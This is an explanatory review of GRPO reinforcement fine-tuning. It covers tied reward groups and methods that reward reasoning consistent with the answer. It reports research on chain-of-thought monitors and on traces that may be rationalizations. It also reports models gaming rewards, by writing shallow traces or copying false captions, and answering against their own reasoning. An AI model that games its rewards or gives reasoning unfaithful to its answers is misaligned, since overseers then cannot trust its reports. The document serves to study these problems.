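# Rewarding Evidence-Consistent Reasoning to Break Ties Among Correct Answers in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning

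## What happens in training when every answer earns the same reward?

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model produces answers to a set of questions, a program or a second model scores each answer, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics, programming and other fields where a program can check a result, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it gives a careful derivation and a lucky guess the same value. One proposed remedy is to add a reward for reasoning whose stated evidence (the facts, passages, observations or steps given in support) fits the answer. The case for it begins with how the most common training method works. The model learns only from differences in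 reward between its answers to the same question, and correct answers all earn the same reward.

### One question, eight attempts

Suppose a model receives a company's annual report and must say in which year the company first made a profit. The correct answer is 2019. The training program samples eight responses, which differ in wording and sometimes in result. Each response, called a rollout, consists of a reasoning trace (the text the model writes before its answer) and a final answer. One rollout quotes the line of the income table where the loss turns into a profit and answers 2019. Another gives the same answer but cites a sentence about record sales, which has no bearing on profit. A third answers 2019 after quoting a sentence that appears nowhere in the report. A checker that compares only final answers with the reference gives all three a reward of 1, and gives a rollout that ends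 with 2017 a reward of 0.

The training method decides what happens with those numbers. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the one that now dominates, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method PPO needs a separate estimate of how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and uses the average reward of the rollouts for the same question as its yardstick. With it, a model of seven billion parameters rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$, GRPO computes

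$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes every token of the rollout (every word or fragment of a word) more likely, a negative one makes every token less likely, and its size sets how strongly. For a group of eight with rewards of 1 and 0, the numbers are these:

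| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

In the last row, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Programmers either add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantage to zero by rule, as Liu, Xu and colleagues do in *SCOPE-RL* (2026). Either way, every rollout in the tied group gets an advantage of exactly zero.

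When every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of the advantage is zero before it is divided by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, therefore also produces zero advantages for a tied group. The division may matter little for ordinary accuracy too. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) compared training with and without it under the same right-or-wrong reward and found nearly identical overall accuracy.

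### Why disagreement sets the size of the update

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact relation between a group's disagreement and how far it moves the model. Take a group of $G$ rollouts, $k$ of them correct. For each rollout there is a direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average of these directions over the correct rollouts and $\bar{s}_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. A correct rollout has the advantage $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and a wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Adding up all the contributions and dividing by $G$ puts the same weight, $k(G-k)/(G^2\sigma)$, on both averages, with opposite signs. Since $\sigma^2 = k(G-k)/G^2$, that weight is simply $\sigma$, and the update is

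$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The whole update is therefore multiplied by $\sigma$, the same standard deviation that appears in the denominator of the advantage. For the same contrast between right and wrong rollouts, a group with seven correct rollouts out of eight produces an update about two-thirds as large as an even split does. Under Dr. GRPO the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, and the same group's update is less than half as large. When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, both multipliers are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

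The identity holds for right-or-wrong rewards and for the first update after sampling. It also leaves out the KL penalty, a term in many recipes that grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself. With this penalty, a tied group still changes the model, but not towards anything the reward favours. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated the effect with 190 MATH problems on which a small model's 512 rollouts had either all succeeded or all failed. In training on only these problems, the penalty dominated the updates. Other recipes, such as the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the penalty, so a tied group contributes nothing to the update.

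### All wrong, all correct, and correct in mixed company

Ties on wrong answers and ties on correct answers are arithmetically identical but have little else in common. When all eight rollouts fail, the model has no success to build on, and there is no correct answer for evidence to support. Remedies for this case aim to produce a correct answer. For instance, in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrite a hard question to include one correct answer from a larger model and one wrong answer from the model in training, without labelling which is which, and then let the smaller model try again.

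When all eight rollouts succeed, the model can evidently answer the question, and the rollouts differ only in their reasoning. This tie does little harm to accuracy, but it is the worst case for the quality of the reasoning, because the reward changes the likelihood of neither the rollout that quotes the income table nor the one that invents a sentence.

In a mixed group, all correct rollouts get the same update. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) derives its size, $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, which depends only on how many of the $G$ rollouts were correct ($k$). With seven correct out of eight, the honest quotation and the invented one each receive +0.38. This follows from the identity, in which correct rollouts enter the update only through their average. The model therefore becomes more likely to produce both, and the only contrast is with the single wrong rollout,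 which receives −2.65.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model split another model's responses to 500 MATH problems into steps and judge each step without knowing whether the final answer was right. In correctly answered problems, 6.6% of the steps were wrong, and GRPO reinforced them along with the rest. In wrongly answered problems, 51.5% of the steps were sound, and GRPO penalized them. The judging model can make mistakes, so these figures are rough, especially the smaller one. Still, only a minority of the reinforced steps were wrong, which limits the potential benefit of removing such errors in mathematics. The potential benefit is greater in tasks where a model can reach the right answer by guessing.

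Adding even a small evidence score could give different rewards to correct rollouts that now earn the same reward, both in all-correct groups and in mixed groups.

### How often groups tie

If each rollout is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ rollouts ties with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts per group, a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups. At 95% accuracy the figure is 66%, while at 50% fewer than 1% of groups tie. Larger groups tie less often, but the rate falls slowly when $p$ is near 0 or 1. With sixteen rollouts and 95% accuracy, 44% of groups are still all correct.

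Real collections of questions contain many that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick used 215,608 problems from the Big-Math collection, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. They calculated that 59% of groups of four would tie, as would 44% of groups of eight, 32% of groups of sixteen and 17% of groups of 64. The model had always succeeded or always failed on 11.2% of the problems, so sampling more rollouts on those could hardly help. These figures describe a fixed model, before any training.

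The share of groups in which every answer earns the same reward tends to grow during training. Yu and colleagues logged an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight and found ties in 58.8% of 16,882 training steps, rising from 53.6% early on to 61.8% late. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, the share climbed towards one as the simulated model mastered its questions. As a run succeeds, fewer groups provide a training signal, and the ties at the end are mostly among correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports a similar pattern on HotpotQA, a document question-answering dataset whose questions require facts from several passages. Its experiments used three possible reward values, where most work uses two. Groups with a single value came to dominate later training, even with larger groups that roughly doubled the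 computation needed to generate rollouts.

Selecting questions carefully makes ties less common but doesn't eliminate them. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, chosen to produce mixed groups, and 28% to 45% of groups still tied. They also report that the share of tied groups in the first hundred steps accounts for 62% of the variation in final accuracy across 245 training configurations. This correlation may overstate how much ties affect accuracy, because the configurations differed in model size and problem difficulty, and either can both raise ties and lower accuracy.

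Whether the tied answers are all wrong or all correct matters more for evidence scores, and the proportions differ sharply between settings. In one of the mathematics runs by He and colleagues, all the answers were wrong in 24.8% of groups and all were correct in 15.2%. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that all the answers were wrong for more than 35% of questions in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

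In text classification, groups of rollouts that are all correct can far outnumber mixed ones. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to predict from peer reviews whether a conference accepted a paper. Because there were only two labels and the model had already learned from worked examples, its eight rollouts usually agreed. At the start of reinforcement fine-tuning, 69.5% of groups were all correct, 8.6% all wrong, and 21.9% mixed. Their two other tasks, on legal contracts and hospital readmissions, followed the same pattern. A correct choice between two labels is very weak evidence of sound reasoning, so correct answers tie most often where correctness is least informative about the justification.

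### Handling ties without looking at the evidence

Most work on tied groups treats them as a waste of computing time. The simplest response is to drop them from the update. DAPO, a training system that Qiying Yu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces them instead. Its procedure, dynamic sampling, draws more questions than the update needs and keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong rollout. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses the same condition. Dynamic sampling still generates the discarded rollouts in full, so it doesn't save the computing time they take.

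Results for filtering are mixed, but it seems to speed up training more reliably than it improves accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues measured 65.0% on MATH for plain GRPO, 67.1% with tied groups dropped, and 68.3% with dynamic sampling, which used 1.8 times the rollout compute. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found that filtering and resampling did slightly worse than plain GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaging 70.6 against 71.2 over four benchmarks. In the classification tasks of Zhou and colleagues, filtering added a point or less to the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, but training reached its peak three to five times sooner in wall-clock time.

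A trainer can avoid some useless rollouts by choosing better questions in advance. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts the model's success rate on each question before sampling and keeps questions in the middle range. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) surveys such methods, several of which aim for questions the model solves about half the time. *ReNCE* (2026) favors harder questions. It samples first, keeps questions on which at least half the rollouts fail, and permanently drops questions once the success rate passes 80%. Zhang and colleagues start with eight rollouts per question, then use the remaining rollouts on questions with no correct answers, adding a few at a time until one succeeds. Combined with some pruning of surplus rollouts, this cut computation by about 48% with no loss of accuracy.

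Another family of methods keeps the tied group but gives it a nonzero advantage. He and colleagues add imaginary rewards to the group before computing the mean and standard deviation. Adding one imaginary reward of 0.5 to a group of eight correct rollouts gives each real rollout an advantage of about +0.35. The method reached 74.1% on MATH in the comparison above, well ahead of filtering. That margin may be inflated, because plain GRPO in the same experiments lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 86.3% to 65.3%, which suggests an unusually weak baseline. The method also gives all eight rollouts in the example the same advantage, so it reinforces good and bad reasoning equally.

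Shaping by token entropy distinguishes between parts of a response. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Yu and colleagues describe a method, RL-ZVP, that uses entropy to give tied groups non-zero advantages. Their own method uses entropy to weight tokens and to mark progress through a response. For tied groups, its signal comes from how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference copy, and the sign depends on whether the answer was correct. The full method, which combines several changes, raised average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks from 18.1% to 22.9% for a three-billion-parameter model. Both entropy and the shift from the reference copy are calculated from the model's probabilities, without comparing a cited sentence to the document it should come from.

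The most recent side-by-side test gives these repairs little support. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a model that turns planning problems, such as assigning ships to berths, into code for a mathematical solver. Its developers compared plain GRPO with three alternatives, running each for 200 updates. One gave fewer rollouts to questions the model had just answered perfectly, one added a stored correct solution to all-wrong groups, and one trained the model to make every rollout in all-wrong groups less likely. Plain GRPO had the best peak, solving 50.0% of validation problems, against 49.2%, 49.7% and 47.2% for the alternatives. Adding stored solutions raised success on hard training questions from 4.4% to 37.8%, but the benefit did not carry over to new questions. The top scores are too close to rank the methods, because numerical noise alone made the same untrained model's score vary from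 33.9% to 40.1% at the start of the four runs.

A finer reward did better in the same project. The developers graded failures, giving 0 to code that runs but returns a wrong value, −0.1 to a formulation of the problem that has no solution, and −0.15 to broken syntax. All-wrong groups then often contained different rewards, and the share of hard test problems solved at the first attempt rose from 25.5% under right-or-wrong scoring to 34.4%. But a matching value earns 1 however the model arrived at it, so all-correct groups stay tied. A filter that keeps only groups with both right and wrong answers would discard them before any finer score could separate them.

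## Does rewarding correct answers already produce reasoning that supports them?

Giving every correct rollout the same reward could still improve reasoning indirectly. A model that reasons well should reach the right answer more often, so rewarding right answers might make good reasoning more common. If this effect were strong and reliable, an evidence score would require extra computation for little benefit.

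### The theorem that GRPO favors sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a version of this argument for GRPO. They divide reasoning traces into sound ones, which are logically accurate and complete, and unsound ones. Let $s$ be the share of sound traces, $\alpha$ the probability that a sound trace leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the same probability for an unsound trace. The mean reward is $\mu = s\alpha + (1-s)\beta$. In a large group, the average advantages are

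$$\text{sound: } \frac{\alpha-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{\beta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the first is positive and the second negative, so on average the update makes sound traces more likely.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that sound traces are more likely than unsound ones to end in the right answer, which Wen and colleagues expect because pre-training gives a model a strong tendency to reason logically. The second is that the group is large enough for stable averages and its rewards are not all equal, so that $\sigma$ is above zero. Wen and colleagues concede that the first assumption can fail, because a bias from pre-training may happen to produce right answers, and GRPO would then reinforce that bias.

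Suppose half the traces are sound, and that sound traces give the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The mean reward is 0.6, and on average sound traces earn 0.3 more than the mean and unsound ones 0.3 less. Dividing these differences by the rewards' standard deviation of 0.49 gives average advantages of +0.61 and −0.61, which push the model strongly towards sound reasoning.

When the model improves until both kinds of trace always reach the right answer, both earn exactly the mean reward of 1, so the gap is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which violates the second assumption, so the theorem does not apply to tied groups. The push weakens well before that point. If sound traces always succeed and unsound ones succeed 90% of the time, the gaps shrink to +0.05 and −0.05.

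Even in the first case, GRPO discourages unsound traces on average only because 70% of them end in a wrong answer. It treats all correct rollouts in a group alike, so it also reinforces the other 30%, which make up a quarter of the correct rollouts.

Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall during training as accidental links between bad reasoning and right answers fade. But the reward may instead raise $\beta$, because after an unsound trace, the update still favors the right answer over the wrong one. If $\beta$ reaches $\alpha$, sound reasoning no longer increases the expected reward.

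### What happens to mathematical reasoning during training

Wen and colleagues tested whether sound reasoning spreads by rerunning the DAPO recipe on a 32-billion-parameter base model and checking the traces with a judge (a language model that scores other models' responses). Among correct answers to training questions, the share with sound traces rose steadily from the first steps. Within 20 steps, the share also rose on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems outside the training data.

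The effect was limited, however. After 180 steps of the same run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. Most groups for those questions would be tied, so the outcome reward could do little to correct the remaining flaws.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning behind correct answers did not become more reliable in a similar setting. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and used a larger model to look for unreliable reasoning in its correct rollouts. Accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of correct rollouts stayed near 30%, so the number of flawed correct rollouts grew. When they gave these rollouts the same reward as wrong answers, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended well above the ordinary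 run's. This is good evidence that the flaws mattered, although it depends on the larger model's judgments, which can mistake an unusual step for a bad one.

Some correct answers with flawed reasoning are probably guesses. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) took correct rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models, removed the last tenth of each trace, and had the model finish it again. Some of the new endings were wrong, and short traces were less reliable. If a trace can still lead to a different answer when it is 90% complete, its reasoning only weakly supports the correct one, but an outcome reward reinforces all of its tokens.

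Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training on outcome rewards. They planted arithmetic errors in its reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. For the main type of error, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The model's answers evidently improved without a clearer internal representation of errors. The study covers one small model on school arithmetic and doesn't measure whether the written reasoning improved.

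### "Monitorability as a free gift"

Outcome rewards might also make it easier for readers to tell from a trace what shaped the answer, even where they don't make the reasoning more rigorous. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied this property, called monitorability, in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used GRPO to train two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and the required format.

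Their main test adds a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B. Another language model, the monitor, is used to classify from the trace whether the hint influenced the answer. The score combines how often the monitor detects real influence with how often it avoids false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

Monitorability rose without being rewarded, but mostly early in training, and how much it rose depended on the training questions. The table shows the gains averaged over both models. The early column uses the best result from the first 300 steps, which somewhat overstates the early gain, and the late column shows the change from that peak.

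| Training questions | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All types, including code | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Training on instruction-following questions, which require an answer to satisfy stated constraints, improved monitorability even when it came after training on the other subjects. Adding 600 steps of it raised the larger model's peak monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Allowing longer responses during training lowered the smaller model's score from 0.36 to 0.29, although its accuracy improved slightly. Across the experiments, better performance did not reliably indicate better monitorability.

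The likely mechanism also calls for caution. Higher scores were associated with less varied output, more attention to the question (the model drew more heavily on the question's words when producing later ones), and less attention from the answer to the trace. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a model could base both its reasoning and its answer on the prompt, leaving the trace as a plausible rationalization. They partly addressed this concern with a second test, in which they changed a trace's conclusion and checked whether the answer changed with it. The results followed the hint scores closely for the larger model, but the relation varied by subject for the smaller one.

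Rewarding correct answers produces reasoning that supports them in some settings, but developers can't count on it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead trains models directly for monitorability.

### Vision-language models that contradict their own reasoning

The clearest evidence against relying on outcome rewards comes from models that answer questions about images. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, first tested five open models that other groups had built by training the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL with reinforcement learning. The questions were about counting and spatial relations, such as how many chairs a picture shows or whether a lamp is above a table.

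They then changed the accompanying text but not the image. They added a false caption (for instance, that the picture shows five chairs), inserted a false statement at the start of the model's reasoning, or supplied empty reasoning so that the model had to answer immediately. False text caused large drops in accuracy, and adding a disclaimer to it in some trials recovered part of the loss.

Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the conclusion of the trace matches the final answer. They say this doesn't establish what happened inside the model. In one response, the model writes a step-by-step trace concluding that a room has one curtain, then selects the option for two. Two is correct, so an outcome reward would give the response full marks.

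A 32-billion-parameter judge applied the check. To test it, the experimenters had three people label each of 600 responses from two of the models, and the judge agreed with the majority on 91.8% of them. It was slightly too strict, rating 65.3% of responses consistent, compared with 70.8% for the human labelers. Even by the human count, nearly three in ten answers did not match the reasoning before them. Two-thirds of the responses began with false reasoning that the experimenters had inserted, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But the models whose accuracy held up best against false text were also the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions. Their accuracy seems to have held up partly because their answers did not depend on what they had written.

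Commercial models, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much more consistent, so the problem is not inherent in the questions. However, the comparison can't show which part of those models' training made the difference.

To see what reinforcement learning contributed, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL themselves with GRPO, using eight rollouts per question. A correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1. They used three training sets: about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, the same questions plus 2,100 geometry problems, and that larger set with text that was either true or false added to 40% of the spatial and counting questions.

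Accuracy rose in all three cases, but consistency generally fell, even on unaltered questions. The added text made the model much better at resisting false captions but did not stop this decline. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) also reports that outcome rewards made correct but inconsistent answers more common in multimodal training. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between sets of training data.

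Zhao and colleagues then gave credit for a correct answer only if a judge found the trace consistent with it. As intended, this kept accuracy and consistency from diverging, and the model generally gave more answers that were both correct and consistent on unaltered questions. However, the model became too likely to follow misleading text.

Combining the new reward with the added true and false text made training unstable and often led to collapse. When the added text was true, copying it was an easy way to earn full reward, since the answer would be correct and the reasoning would match. The model learned to copy false text too. It repeated a false caption about celery sticks when asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and answered "celery sticks". A model trained with the added text but without the consistency requirement wrote its own description of the picture and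 correctly answered "carrot sticks".

The celery answer is consistent with its stated evidence, but an agreement check can't detect that the evidence is false. This reward also doesn't distinguish between rollouts that are all correct and consistent, so groups made up entirely of such rollouts still tie.

### Why the studies disagree

The task probably explains much of the difference. The DAPO questions have whole-number answers that are hard to guess, so a model that reasons badly usually gets no reward. Many of the image questions offer only two options, and a model may recognize the answer from the picture regardless of the reasoning in its trace. In the theorem's terms, $\beta$ is then close to $\alpha$.

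The trials with empty reasoning support this explanation. Across the five open models and five sets of questions, removing the reasoning changed accuracy by less than two percentage points in 21 of 25 cases. When reasoning contributes so little to the answer, rewarding the answer is unlikely to improve the reasoning. The same may hold for text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) found that the trace's influence on the answer fell in 19 of 40 tasks, and that models often learned the affected tasks equally well without reasoning.

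Task differences can't fully explain why the results differ, since Wen et al. and Ding et al. both studied mathematics. Their models differed in size and prior training, which would change the starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They also used different judges, and a stricter judge would find more flaws in the same traces.

The studies also measure different things. Wen and colleagues test whether the reasoning is sound, Xiong and colleagues mainly whether it reveals the influence of a hint, and Zhao and colleagues whether its conclusion matches the answer. In the earlier example of the annual report, the rollout that invents a sentence and answers 2019 would pass Zhao's test but fail Wen's. Outcome rewards could therefore improve one of these qualities while damaging another. None of the three studies applied all three tests to the same training run, so we can't tell how much of their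 disagreement comes from measuring different things.

A developer deciding whether to add an evidence score can first run a simple test by removing the reasoning and measuring how far accuracy falls. If accuracy barely changes, the outcome reward is unlikely to be improving the reasoning. If it falls sharply, the outcome reward may account for much of the improvement in reasoning early in training, and an evidence score would matter more later, once most answers are correct.

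## How can a check tell whether the reasoning leads to the stated answer?

An agreement check tests whether a model's reasoning trace leads to its final answer. It doesn't test whether the evidence in the trace is true. For example, if the conclusion in the trace is one curtain and the final answer is two, a reader can spot the mismatch without seeing the picture, and the check automates that comparison. Simpler checks extract a conclusion from the trace and compare it with the answer. Others give the trace back to a model and see which answer the model then favors.

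### Comparing two labels

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used the plainest version as a gate on the reward. Their models read a short description of a management study and predicted which of four tiers of journal had published it. Write $\hat{y}$ for the tier the model gave as its answer, $\hat{y}_{\text{trace}}$ for the tier its reasoning implied, and $y$ for the true tier. The reward was

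$$R = \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{trace}}]\; r(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $r$ is 1 for the right tier, 0.3 for a neighboring one and 0 otherwise. The first factor is 1 if the two tiers match and 0 if they differ, so a correct answer earned nothing when the reasoning pointed elsewhere. In a group of correct answers, this gate separates the rollouts only if at least one trace implies a different tier.

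The trained model reached 40.3% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Models trained to output the tier directly, without reasoning, reached 55.0% to 59.2%. The trained model's accuracy fell sharply when its reasoning and answer disagreed, and came close to that of the directly trained models when they agreed. These results don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the comparison models were trained by an entirely different method. In describing the reward, Gong and colleagues also give no error rate for the step that infers a tier from the trace.

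Finding a trace's conclusion can be hard because the trace may weigh several options and never plainly choose one. In *CLARITY*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried using fixed text patterns to find the conclusion. Answer accuracy was 11.4% lower than when a language model read the trace. The model being trained had learned to write short responses that fitted the patterns.

### A small language model as the reader

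The main version of CLARITY, which Lin and colleagues built for multiple-choice exams in law and medicine, uses a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters to read the trace. In a pilot run with ordinary outcome rewards on Chinese judicial exam questions, accuracy rose, but the share of responses with contradictory logic grew from 7% to 31%. In some responses, the model rejected every option in its trace but still chose one. In others, it accepted several options but included only some of them in its answer, or settled on one option and answered with another.

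The reader receives the question and the trace, and lists the options identified as correct in the trace. A program compares this list with the final answer. A correct answer adds 1 point, and a mismatch or a trace without clear verdicts subtracts 1 point. A correct answer with contradictory reasoning therefore scores no higher than a wrong answer with consistent reasoning. The reader needs no legal or medical knowledge, only the ability to understand phrases such as "option B is invalid because".

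Before this reward begins, a first stage on 500 questions rewards the model for discussing the options one by one, whether or not the answer is right. Without this stage, the model soon learned to write short, superficial traces that gave the reader little to object to. The full method also makes harder questions by recombining options from easy ones. The table gives averages over law and medicine for a seven-billion-parameter model.

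| Training | Accuracy | Consistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward | 61.1% | 75.3% | 51.4% |
| First stage and consistency reward | 59.3% | 91.6% | 56.0% |
| Full CLARITY, with recombined questions | 61.3% | 91.8% | 58.9% |

Accuracy was nearly the same after CLARITY as after ordinary training, but more of the correct answers had reasoning that matched them. On the law questions, 285 of 1,236 correct answers (23%) had mismatched reasoning after ordinary training, compared with 42 of 1,192 (3.5%) after CLARITY. On law exams, an agreement check can therefore often distinguish between answers that are equally correct.

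To estimate the reader's error rate, Lin and colleagues compared its judgments with those of DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. The seven-billion-parameter reader detected 94% of the inconsistencies that DeepSeek-V3 found, while readers with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters detected 40% and 21%. These rates reflect missed contradictions but not false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 is also an imperfect standard, since its verdicts had a correlation of 0.61 with those of a human annotator who checked 100 responses in each field. The weaker readers also harmed training. With the 1.5-billion-parameter reader, the model drifted towards simple, shallow traces that such a reader could easily parse.

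One expert in each field scored 50 responses on a five-point scale. CLARITY raised the average score for sound logic from 3.3 to 3.5, and the average for accurate use of domain knowledge also rose by 0.2. With so few responses and one rater per field, these gains are weak evidence that better agreement improved the reasoning. The extra reading lengthened training from about eight hours to at least a day.

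### A trained classifier

A small classifier can do the same job faster. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat agreement as textual entailment: whether the sentence "The final answer is" followed by the answer follows from the question and trace. They collected traces from four vision-language models at different points in training and had GPT-5 label them as consistent or inconsistent. They used about 90,000 of these examples to train and test the classifier, which outputs a probability of agreement that becomes the extra reward.

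CORA has the most fully measured error rates of the checks described here. Its classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87.3% of held-out examples, but its reliability varied by subject.

| Questions | Accuracy | Inconsistent traces caught | Consistent traces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 81.0% | 75.7% | 13.9% |
| Spatial relations | 89.2% | 87.4% | 8.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 97.3% | 97.5% | 2.9% |

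False alarms are especially harmful in a tied group, because nothing else separates the rollouts. Suppose eight mathematics rollouts are all correct and consistent, and a trainer uses the classifier's verdicts as a yes-or-no reward. If errors are independent, the classifier wrongly flags at least one rollout in 70% of such groups. If it flags exactly one, that rollout receives an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer among seven correct ones. CORA uses probabilities, which soften the verdicts but don't remove the errors. The measured error rates also come from models that had never trained against the classifier. A model trained against it may learn to exploit mistakes that the held-out examples did not reveal.

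Inconsistency fell on all five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model. On visual puzzles it fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. Results for smaller models were mixed. For a two-billion-parameter model on the MathVision benchmark, inconsistency rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning, which leaves little for a consistency reward to improve.

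In one experiment on spatial questions, Cao and colleagues replaced the classifier with a stricter judge, GPT-4o-mini. The resulting model was inconsistent less often (6.0% against 7.4%) but also less accurate (75.3% against 78.2%). More of its answers were consistent but wrong, as one would expect if it had learned to match its answers to its reasoning at the expense of accuracy.

All these readers score one trace at a time, but one judge in *Prioritizing the Best* ranks the traces of several correct answers against each other.

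### GRPO-CARE: how likely is the answer after this trace?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can be used to measure how strongly a trace favors an answer without putting the trace's conclusion into words. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) built a reward on this idea. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about first-person videos of everyday tasks, in which the model sees the task so far and chooses the next action from a list.

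For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model in training samples a group of rollouts, and each receives the usual reward for a correct answer and the required format.
2. The program keeps the rollouts whose accuracy reward is at least the group's average (and at least 0.1). With right-or-wrong scoring, these are the correct ones.
3. A reference model reads the video, the question and the trace of each remaining rollout. The program averages the probabilities that this model gives to the tokens of the answer.
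4. The program caps each average at 0.95, so that the model gains nothing from pushing the figure towards certainty.
5. It computes the mean of the capped values and subtracts a margin of 0.01. Each remaining rollout at or above this threshold earns a bonus of 0.5.

The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its parameters move 0.5% of the way towards that model's current parameters, so it can benefit from what that model learns without following every fluctuation. Chen and colleagues also remove the KL penalty.

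Rollouts can still earn the bonus when every answer is correct. All the accuracy rewards then equal the average, so every rollout passes the filter in step 2, and at least one earns the bonus because the highest likelihood is always above the threshold. Suppose eight correct rollouts have capped likelihoods of 0.95 (five times), 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. The mean is 0.881 and the threshold is 0.871, so six rollouts earn the bonus and two don't. Their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 respectively, whereas ordinary GRPO would give all eight an advantage of zero. The group remains tied only if every likelihood reaches the threshold, for instance because all of them hit the cap, since every rollout then earns the same bonus.

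Chen and colleagues tested the trained models in familiar kitchens, unfamiliar kitchens, and unfamiliar settings with new kinds of tasks. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer.

| Training | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New settings and tasks | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 52.3% | 53.2% | 46.7% | 57.9% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4% | 54.4% | 51.3% | 70.0% |
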